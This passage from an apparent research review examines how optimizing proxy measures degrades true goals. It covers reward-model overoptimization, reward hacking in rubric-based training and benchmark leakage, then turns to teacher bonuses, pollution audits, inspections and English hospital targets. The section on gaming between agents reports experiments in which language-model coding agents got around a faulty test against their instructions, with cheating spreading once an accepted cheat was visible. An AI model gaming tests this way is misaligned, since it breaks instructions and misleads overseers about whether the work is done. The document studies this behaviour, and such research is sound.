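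They also measured how well a panel of judges picks answers in practice. A weak language model produced 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and the judges picked one answer per problem. A panel that averaged five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than a single judge did on average. For another 27% of the problems, the panel picked a wrong answer even though at least one of the 32 was correct. None of the more sophisticated ways of combining the scores was reliably better than a plain average.

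Earlier experiments had found larger benefits. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had, and trained five proxies that differed only in their random starting points. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, using all five proxies improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single proxy. When they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people, the improvement was up to about 75%.

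With the mislabelled data, overoptimization still occurred when the regulator averaged the five scores, but not when it took the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement between them. Under reinforcement learning, these last two methods reduced overoptimization, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Stopping it with a single proxy required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

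Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons and were less optimistic. They trained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary examples, but they often disagreed about the answers that strong selection produced. On a task of summarizing online posts, the researchers picked the best of many summaries and counted how often a larger reward model scored it above one from the original system:

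| Reward used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five reward models built on the same language model | 87.3% |
| Five reward models built on separately trained language models | 90.0% |

The more independent panel gave more than twice the improvement of the other. But some failures got past every panel. When the researchers trained a chat assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the original data to about half. Training for good summaries doubled their length, while training for factual accuracy made them short and vague. All five members of the panel gave these changes higher scores, so averaging the scores could not remove the incentive to make them. The experiments suggest that the separate origins of a panel's members matter more than how many members it has.

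### More criteria, random draws and caps

A rubric offers another kind of diversity, because each criterion covers a different aspect of quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, and each question had its own list of criteria. One language model graded the answers against these criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results.

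The quality of the marking made a large difference. The weaker marker agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the stronger marker agreed on 92% of both. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weaker marker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger marker, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker marker peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger one kept improving.

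The weaker marker made about seven times as many of these errors, but both made the same kinds in almost the same proportions. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for claims that the answer implied but didn't state, and for discussing roughly the right topic. A regulator who used both markers would therefore get less protection than from two markers that made different kinds of errors.

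Better marking also could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Even with the stronger marker, judges who used the rubric scored the trained model above the original, but judges who assessed overall quality without it scored the original higher. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. This resembles what the theorems about omitted features predict, although the evidence linking the decline to the rubric's content is only correlational.

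*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes varying the rubric at random. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method drops some of the criteria at every training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. If every criterion is equally likely to be dropped, the answers that score best on average should stay much the same, as with other random draws among measures. Any benefit must therefore come mainly from how the model learns during training, perhaps because it has less chance to settle on a trick that satisfies only a few criteria.

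Capping each measure changes the incentive more directly. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to continue everyday conversations. One reward compared the wording of the model's reply with that of a real reply, and another checked whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They judged overall quality by a separate set of automatic measures. As training raised either reward, quality improved up to a point and then declined.

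They then trained the model to reach these points without exceeding them, adjusting the weight on each reward automatically, and performance improved. But because the rewards were correlated, the best caps for the two together differed from the best cap for each alone. Similarly, a school that found the best cap for attendance alone might have to change it once it also rewarded test scores. Finding the caps also required occasional measurements of true quality, for which the experiment used automatic scores instead of human ratings.

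### Gaming that spreads between agents

Using many agents gives no more assurance than using many judges if the agents influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this on 20,111 AI agents, using six commercial language models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these instructions.

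When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% for another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

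Suppose a firm has 16 agents, each with a 7% chance of cheating when alone. If they acted independently, about one would cheat. If one agent's cheating were accepted and entered into a shared record, and 94% of the others then followed its example, about 15 would cheat. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore badly underestimate the risk to the team.

Acceptance was a large part of the cause. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such message. This fits Haig's concern about clear criteria. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

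In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Other agents can learn a working method from a rejected cheat, and Vaid suggests testing whether removing it from the record would help. Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when a teammate's cheat carried no label, but 82% did when the record had already marked it as accepted.

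Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one of the two problems he used, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of them involved programming with a single faulty test, so they are better evidence of how gaming spreads than of how often it starts.

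The results give some support to John and colleagues' suggestion of limiting contact between teams. But isolation also makes it harder for agents to build on one another's good work, because they do this through the same shared record that spreads tricks.

### Reused tests and leaked tests

Machine learning also has a well-documented case where years of optimizing a measure did little harm. Researchers had competed for almost a decade to raise their models' scores on the same two sets of test images, and many worried that the models had come to fit the quirks of those images. To find out, Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets by closely following the original procedures.

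Accuracy was lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one on the new. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images. Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores to slightly harder images. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred contests on the website Kaggle and found little sign of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).

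Simple statistics explain part of this. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and a researcher picks the one with the highest score on 10,000 test questions. If their errors are independent, luck will inflate the winner's score by only about one percentage point. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect further because there are fewer independent chances of a lucky score. With a correlation of 0.75 between the models' errors, the inflation would be about half a point. Similar errors are helpful here, although they make a panel of judges less useful.

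*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a model's best settings and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of them, but at least some in the rest.

All of this assumes that the test questions stay out of the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four recent language models on 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that some could write out test questions and answers that nobody had shown them during the test. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark together with their reference solutions. The paper then recalculated each model's average score, giving no credit for leaked items:

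| Model | Original average | Average without credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is harsh, because a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them. If all four models would have earned at least two-thirds of their lost points that way, ERNIE would still come first. Both the original and corrected rankings are uncertain, because nobody can tell from the scores alone how many points each model got through memorization.

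In a controlled experiment, *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model to memorize 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions, while the much more capable GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On new questions of the same kind, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and the small model scored 74%.

Reusing a test and leaking it inflate scores in different ways. A researcher who sees only scores has to find lucky models by trial and error, which is slow when the test is large. A model trained on the answers can get a perfect score without any of the ability the test is meant to measure. Leaks can be accidental, because old and popular benchmarks appear widely in the web pages that developers use for training. A larger test would reduce the effects of luck, but only new questions protect against memorized answers.

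### From models to institutions

The formula for correlated judges is ordinary statistics, so it applies equally to people. If eight examiners have the same training and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, together they provide less information than two independent examiners. A school inspectorate could learn more by adding one person with a different background than by adding several with the same training. The comparison between random and systematic errors should also apply to people, since a teacher, like a language model, can exploit only the mistakes she can expect examiners to repeat.

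The numbers from these experiments do not carry over to human organisations. Few employers compare thousands of candidates for one job, so a single round of hiring is often in the range where stronger selection still helps, but years of promotion and imitation can add up to much stronger selection. A language model can pad an answer without effort, whereas people get tired, worry about their reputations and sometimes care about the goal. The agents in most of Vaid's experiments were also copies of one model, so they were likely to respond to an incentive in the same way, while a group of teachers would vary more. Vaid compares the agents' behaviour to people's tendency to follow what others in their group do, but language models learn from human writing, so the resemblance is not independent evidence about people.

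Most institutions also lack anything like a gold score. A ministry that pays schools for results sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. To detect the fall, someone has to measure what pupils know in a way that has no consequences for the schools.

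## Experiments that changed how people were measured

In some field experiments, researchers randomly choose which schools, factories or police stations will work under a new rule, then measure the goal separately from the proxy that the rule rewards. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the rule. Trials of teacher pay use this method to test whether rewarding a measure necessarily damages the goal.

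### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers of grades 4 to 8 at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from the 100 in a trial by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010). The prizes went to teachers in the schools with the best or most improved average on district exams. They ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. To stop schools from gaining by keeping weak pupils away, the scoring formula gave absent pupils 15 out of 100 on multiple-choice papers, where guessing would earn about 25, and 0 on the English essay.

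By the second year, schools in the scheme were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) About two-thirds of this lead came from more of the already enrolled pupils taking the exams. The charity had also intended the penalty for absence to reduce dropping out, but the dropout rate did not change.

Getting more pupils to take the exam was an easy way to raise a school's total under the formula. Across seven exam papers, the formula gave an absent pupil about 13 points on average, while the average score was 38. Persuading one average pupil to pay the $2 exam fee therefore added as much to the school's total as raising 25 pupils' scores by a point each.

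The other third of the gain came from higher exam scores, which rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. To see whether pupils had learned more, the charity set its own exam in all 100 schools, with no prizes attached. In the second year, the scheme's effect on this exam was close to zero. Teachers held more test preparation sessions, but their attendance did not improve, and they were absent about 20% of the time. In a survey, 75% of teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils reported no increase. After the prizes ended, schools in the scheme no longer scored higher on the formula than the other schools.

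The proxy therefore rose much more than the goal, but Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that broader learning suffered. Their estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant. The charity's exam also changed from multiple-choice in the first year, like the district exams, to mostly fill-in-the-blank in the second. In the first year, the scheme had small positive effects on both exams, neither statistically significant. The gap may have opened because teachers had learned how to win prizes, or because the new format no longer rewarded skill at multiple-choice tests.

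### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

A larger trial in India had a more encouraging result. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh to three groups of 100. In one group, each teacher earned 500 rupees for every percentage point her own pupils' average score in mathematics and language improved. In another, all teachers in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's improvement. The third group had no bonuses. The expected bonus was about 3% of annual pay.

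Muralidharan and Sundararaman published the results of the first two years in 2011. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, followed the schools for five years, although a lottery ended the bonuses in half of them after the third. The table compares the individual bonuses with the Kenyan prizes, with effects in standard deviations:

| | Kenya, second year | Andhra Pradesh, after five years of individual bonuses |
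|---|---|---|
| Rewarded tests | 0.14 | 0.54 in mathematics, 0.35 in language |
| Unrewarded tests | About 0 | 0.52 in science, 0.30 in social studies |

Pupils in schools with bonuses also did better on questions that were hard to prepare for by drilling. On mathematics questions repeated from earlier years, pupils in schools without bonuses got 32.2% right, and those in schools with individual bonuses scored 10.3 percentage points higher. On new questions, pupils in schools without bonuses got 27.4% right, and the gain from individual bonuses was 9.2 points. There were also gains on questions that weren't multiple-choice and on ones that tested a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way.

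This is good evidence against the view that rewarding an incomplete measure must damage what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that measured and unmeasured features compete for the same resources. But in these schools, work on the rewarded subjects seems to have helped the others, perhaps because a child who reads and calculates better also learns more science. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks allows for such benefits.

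The evidence has gaps, however. Only one year group spent all five years under the scheme, and by the end 56% of its original pupils in the schools without bonuses had left or missed the test. The rate was similar in the other groups of schools, so the loss did not necessarily bias the comparison, but the results describe only the pupils who stayed and took the test. The science and social studies scores show that teachers did not sacrifice these two unrewarded subjects, but the tests did not measure curiosity or how long the knowledge lasted.

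### Why the two trials differ

Low effort by teachers was common in both places, so it can't explain the difference. About a quarter of India's government teachers were absent on any given day, and a fifth of teachers in the Kenyan schools. Rewards did little to raise attendance in either trial, but in Andhra Pradesh the teachers who did turn up spent more of their time teaching.

The group bonuses in Andhra Pradesh provide the strongest clue, because the same trial assigned individual and group bonuses at random. The two worked equally well in the first year. After that, group bonuses worked less well than individual ones, and pupils who spent five years under them did not score significantly better than pupils in schools without bonuses. From the second year on, schools with group bonuses outscored schools without bonuses only on repeated questions.

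A shared bonus gives each teacher much less reason to work than an individual one. In a school with four teachers and classes of equal size, a teacher who raises her class's average by one point earns 500 rupees under the individual scheme but only 125 under the group scheme, because the school's average rises by a quarter of a point. Kenya's prizes also depended on the whole school, which typically had six teachers in the upper grades. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that weak, shared rewards may encourage actions that take little effort and raise scores on the formula, while strong individual rewards make it worthwhile to teach better.

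Raising the stakes may not always make gaming worse. When the stakes are low, only the easiest ways of raising the proxy are worth the trouble, and those may be the ones that bypass the goal. The evidence is mixed, since pupils under group bonuses also did somewhat better in science and social studies for part of the trial.

The formulas also treated absent pupils differently. From its third year, the Indian scheme scored an absent pupil five points below her target, so getting a pupil who would just reach her target to take the test was worth five points. In Kenya, getting an average pupil to take the exam was worth about 25. The Kenyan district exams were almost entirely multiple-choice, while the Indian tests mixed formats and repeated only 16% of their mathematics questions and 10% of their language questions. The mixed formats and low repetition made it harder for Indian teachers to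 raise scores without teaching more.

Longer experience may help agents find loopholes. Some Kenyan teachers did not realize until the first award ceremony that absent pupils lowered their chances of winning, and the scheme's effect on formula scores grew from 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations the following year. In Andhra Pradesh, the individual bonuses kept working for five years. But nearly 70% of the teachers moved to other schools in the fifth year, so most of the teachers under the scheme at the end were new to it. The trial can't rule out that teachers with ten years' experience of the same bonus would find ways around it.

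Local conditions may also matter. Muralidharan argues that in India good teaching differs little from preparing pupils for tests, so diverting effort to the tests does little harm. He also cites experiments in New York City and Tennessee in which bonuses had no effect on achievement.

Neither trial tested whether selection would gradually favour teachers who drill. The Kenyan scheme covered only teachers who worked in the schools when it began, and the Indian one offered bonuses to government employees without threatening anyone's job. Glewwe and colleagues thought incentives would have little effect on who became a teacher in Kenya, because there were already more applicants than posts.

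### Who does the measuring

A measure can also fail because the person who takes it has a reason to get it wrong. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit annual reports by outside auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the samples. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit.

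Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial in 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they made four changes to the audits. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

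The share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution for plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

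The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, which became cleaner but stayed above the limit, so the compliance rate does not reflect most of the benefit. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from honest audits.

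Gujarat kept the same limits and the same list of pollutants. The trial therefore shows that better incentives for whoever takes the measurements can make a nearly useless measure useful, without simplifying the system or adding new targets. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered, because there were too few plants to test each separately and Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to work only in combination. For instance, a flat fee doesn't stop a plant from paying an auditor on the side unless someone also checks the readings. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but the timing was not randomized.

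Agents may also influence a monitor they did not choose. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, examines Chinese cities that do not choose the outside firms that run their air-quality monitors. The cities could still sign separate contracts with these firms, and recorded pollution dropped noticeably around the time they did. The reform led to more such contracts where officials were still eligible for promotion, but had no effect where they were 58 or older. This pattern suggests that ambitious officials were trying to win over the firms, although lower readings can also reflect cleaner air. Two years may have been too short for Gujarat's plants to develop similar relationships with their new auditors.

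### Inspections that agents can predict

Under both the old and the new rules, Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors would come, so they could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found this kind of behaviour across the United States. Many American monitors for airborne particles run only one day in six, because that costs about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for running every day. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates in advance.

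Zou's study comes close to a trial because the six-day monitoring cycle falls on different days of the week, so little apart from the monitoring itself should change every sixth day. Using 13 years of daily satellite observations, Zou found 1.6% less particle pollution around these sites on monitored days than on other days. The gap was over 7% in counties whose recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same counties had recently had clean air. There was no gap around sites that operated every day, and the gap around a six-day site disappeared after its monitor was shut down.

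A gap of this size can decide whether a county passes. The limit on average fine-particle pollution was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a county's monitor recorded an average of 14.9, and pollution was 7% lower on monitored days than on other days. The average over all days would be about 15.8, so the county would pass when it should have failed.

Local governments seem to have played a part. The agency judges counties, not individual factories, and Zou found that cities were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue warnings asking people to pollute less. The evidence also suggests that polluters cut their emissions on monitored days without shifting them to other days. The gaming therefore reduced pollution a little on one day in six, but it made the whole year's air seem cleaner than it was.

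People who know when or where they will be checked may behave well only at those times or places. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) tested whether varying the location helps, using police checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, the trial involved 183 police stations in 11 districts. Some stations always used the location they considered best, and others rotated among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect.

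The police saved more lives by giving up some time at the best location, because drivers learned where the checkpoints were and responded. In the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017) estimates that the best policy would place half of the checks on roads with less drunk driving. The trial is also unusual because it measured road deaths, which are very close to the goal and much harder to fake than test scores. But the results cover only a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it. With more time, drivers might have learned to avoid all three locations.

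Agents also learn from the inspections themselves. Vendors at street markets in Chile were selling hake, whose population was shrinking, during a ban on its sale. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) sent people posing as customers to see what vendors were actually selling. Inspectors visited some groups of markets once a week and others twice, on either a regular or an unpredictable schedule (J-PAL, *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*). Vendors caught selling hake faced a $200 fine.

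Inspections reduced illegal hake sales, but they worked less well when they were predictable or more frequent. The researchers had hoped that frequent visits would stop vendors from moving their sales to other days or nearby markets, but each visit gave vendors another chance to learn the inspectors' routine. If a vendor needs six visits to learn it, weekly inspections protect the fish for six weeks and twice-weekly inspections for only three. Some vendors hid the hake, while others froze it and claimed it was caught before the ban.

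Without the disguised shoppers, officials could have mistaken these tricks for success, because inspectors find less hake both when vendors sell less and when they hide it better. In an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) also report that a simple campaign asking consumers not to buy hake achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme. Vendors can't counter a fall in demand by hiding fish from inspectors. The government chose to expand the campaign.

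Unannounced checks also improved police work. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) tested several reforms in police stations. Only training and visits by decoys posing as members of the public had robust effects. An officer who can't tell a decoy from a genuine visitor has to treat both well.

These results support the theory that unpredictability can prevent gaming, at least when the regulator hides only the time or place of a check. Drivers in Rajasthan knew that the police were looking for drunk drivers, and Chilean vendors knew that selling hake was illegal. The trials did not test Haig's more radical proposal to keep the criteria themselves unclear.

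### One measure against several

None of these trials randomly assigned some agents to one measure and others to several, so they don't directly test diversification, though a few of their details are relevant to it.

The Kenyan prize formula combined exam scores with a penalty for absence. The penalty discouraged schools from excluding weak pupils, but it also made raising turnout the easiest way to win, and turnout produced most of the gain. This fits the earlier arithmetic showing that adding an easily gamed measure to a total draws effort towards that measure. A smaller penalty might have discouraged exclusion without rewarding turnout so heavily.

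In Gujarat, the formula for auditors' pay averaged their errors on nine pollutants. An auditor who reported one pollutant half a standard deviation too low and a similar one half a standard deviation too high could therefore still appear accurate. Nothing suggests that auditors did this, but combining measures can hide failures on each of them. In the unannounced second reading, someone with no stake in the result measured the same pollution again, which was probably harder to game than an additional target would have been.

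A direct test would have to keep total pay constant, because otherwise people judged on more measures would also have more money at stake. One group of teachers might earn a bonus based on mathematics alone, another the same bonus split among four subjects, and a third the same bonus based on one subject drawn at random at the end of the year. All the pupils would then take an exam that had an unfamiliar format and did not affect the bonuses.

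Such a trial would have to be large. With 50 schools in each group, the Kenyan estimates of the effect on exam scores had a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations. If schools elsewhere vary as much, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two schemes would take about 200 schools per scheme, or 600 for all three.

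## The record of targets in schools, hospitals and science

Field experiments usually last a few years and cover a few hundred schools, factories or police stations. National targets can run for decades and affect people's jobs and much of their income, which gives them time and motive to find loopholes. But the evidence from national targets is harder to interpret, because governments usually introduce a target everywhere at once, often alongside other reforms, and much of the data comes from the organisations being judged.

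### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for hospitals, ambulance services and other public health care organisations in England. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, including a few key ones such as waiting times. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public shaming and a higher risk of losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet economic planning.

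According to official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had been required since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. In 2002–03, when the target became a key part of the star ratings, even the worst service reported almost 70%. The target had not changed, so the higher stakes probably caused much of the reported rise, whether through faster ambulances or altered records.

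Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish star ratings, so they offer a rough comparison with England. In March 2003, 10% of patients on Scottish waiting lists for planned hospital admission had waited more than a year, as had 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. English hospitals reported almost no patients waiting that long.

Some of the improvement reported in England did not happen. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Nine hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Other tactics met the wording of a target but not its purpose. Some A&E departments left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways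 and counted them as beds.

The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood report came from a target that covered new eye patients but not follow-up appointments. One hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number is probably higher.

Patients' accounts suggest that A&E waits fell, but that hospitals overstated their success. In 2004–05 the official figures showed 96% of patients spending less than four hours in A&E, while only 77% of patients in a survey said they had, up from 69% two years earlier.

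The star ratings used about 50 kinds of targets but hardly reflected whether treatment worked, so they were an unreliable guide to clinical quality. A hospital with the top rating could still have a very poor clinical service. One study found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

### Looking for the predicted harms

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about the four-hour target. They used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England to check whether the target had reduced effort on things it did not measure or made measured performance look better than it was. They found that waits fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the harms critics had predicted.

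Both papers can be largely right. Bevan and Hood collected cases involving ambulances, eye clinics and surgical waiting lists as well as A&E, while Kelman and Friedman studied a single target. Averages can also hide local damage. If neglect of some patients worsened results by 10% at five of the 155 trusts, the national average would worsen by only about 0.3%. But a collection of cases like Bevan and Hood's can't show how common gaming is.

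Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined how the four-hour A&E target affected patients. They used the large number of patients who left A&E just before the four-hour mark to estimate how waits would have been distributed without the target, and therefore how many patients had left sooner because of it. They could not compare patients before and after the target came into force in 2004 because no systematic data on A&E waits existed from before then.

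They also had to allow for the fact that the hurried patients might already have been sicker. Suppose that, without the target, 900 patients would have left in the last half hour before the deadline, and 1% of them would have died within a month. The target moves 300 more patients into that half hour, from a group with a 2% death rate. If leaving sooner made no difference, 15 of the 1,200 patients would die. If only 13 die, the target has probably prevented two deaths. This reasoning assumes that hospitals did not choose unusually healthy patients to hurry, and there was little sign of such selection in the patients' recorded characteristics.

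The target shortened affected patients' time in A&E by 21 minutes, and their death rate within 30 days fell by 14%. In a 2019 draft, Gruber and colleagues estimated that the reduction in the death rate after a year was 3%.

The target also distorted doctors' decisions. They ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital, apparently just to meet the deadline, since the extra patients received little treatment on the wards. These admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, regardless of how much admissions rose, which suggests that faster care saved lives. On the economics website VoxEU, the researchers caution that this comparison does not prove what caused the fall in deaths.

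A cluster of results just inside a target is therefore ambiguous. In the ambulance data, a spike at eight minutes strongly suggested false records. In A&E, a similar spike at four hours came partly from patients who really were treated sooner and partly from admissions made mainly to meet the deadline. Waiting times alone can't show whether the target was worthwhile, because that depends on how it affected patients.

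Evidence on hospital waits more generally is also mixed. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary from the health economics research organisation OHE, describes a study of 161 English trusts. Trusts with shorter average waits had more patients return to hospital within 28 days, perhaps because they discharged some too early, but their patients also reported larger improvements in health. Other differences between the trusts could explain these correlations.

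### Why scandals are easier to find than successes

Nobody systematically audited the English figures. Bevan and Hood describe the evidence of gaming as haphazard, since it came mainly from particular inquiries and anecdotes. Of the nine trusts that had adjusted their waiting lists, four identified the problem themselves and five were exposed only after pressure from outsiders, so other cases probably never came to light.

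Failures are likely to be overrepresented among the cases people hear about. When a hospital shortens its waits without harming anyone, journalists have little to write about and nobody has a reason to hold an inquiry. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 targets fail badly, and the public hears about half of these failures but only 1% of the other 900 targets. The public would then hear of 50 failures and nine successes, so about 85% of the well-known cases would be failures, although only 10% of targets had failed badly.

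Official statistics have the opposite bias, because gaming makes a target look successful. Governments also tend to introduce targets where performance is unusually poor, so some of the later improvement would have happened anyway. For a fairer estimate, researchers must choose their cases before they know the results, as Kelman and Friedman did by including every trust, and measure the goal separately from the proxy.

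### Paying family doctors on 146 measures

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) was a much larger attempt to reward many things at once. From 2004 it tied up to 25% of family doctors' income to 146 indicators, 76 on clinical care and 70 on practice organisation and patients' experience. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues write in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* that its designers chose so many indicators partly to stop doctors from focusing on a narrow range of activities.

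Practices earned points according to the share of patients for whom they met each target. For most indicators, they earned nothing below 40% and nothing extra above an upper threshold. In 2007 a full score was worth about £31,000 per doctor. Doctors could exclude patients they judged unsuitable for a particular treatment or test, which protected those patients from inappropriate care but also gave doctors a way to raise their scores.

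Doran and colleagues examined the records of about 650,000 patients at 148 English practices. They compared performance on 23 rewarded activities and 19 unrewarded ones with the trends before the QOF. Of the 42 activities, 32 were already improving, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have given the scheme too much credit.

In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities rose above their earlier trends. The four largest gains, each over 30 percentage points, involved checking whether patients smoked. By the third year, 14 rewarded activities were still above trend and six were below it. The unrewarded activities as a group stayed on trend in the first year but had fallen below it by the third. By then, unrewarded measurements, such as checking cholesterol in some patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6 percentage points below trend.

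Unrewarded care continued to improve, but more slowly than its earlier trend predicted. This is consistent with doctors diverting some effort to rewarded care, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks suggests they would. But the harm was far smaller than in the theorems where every omitted feature falls to its minimum.

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The table shows the median difference, in percentage points, between recorded care and what earlier trends predicted:

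| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Reward introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never rewarded | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Reward withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The small gain after three years may understate what the scheme achieved. If a practice already gave a test to 80% of patients and this share had been rising by five points a year, the trend would predict 95% three years later. A practice that reached 92% would count as three points below trend, although it had little room left to improve. Ho and colleagues left out cases where the trend predicted more than 100%, but the problem affects less extreme cases too.

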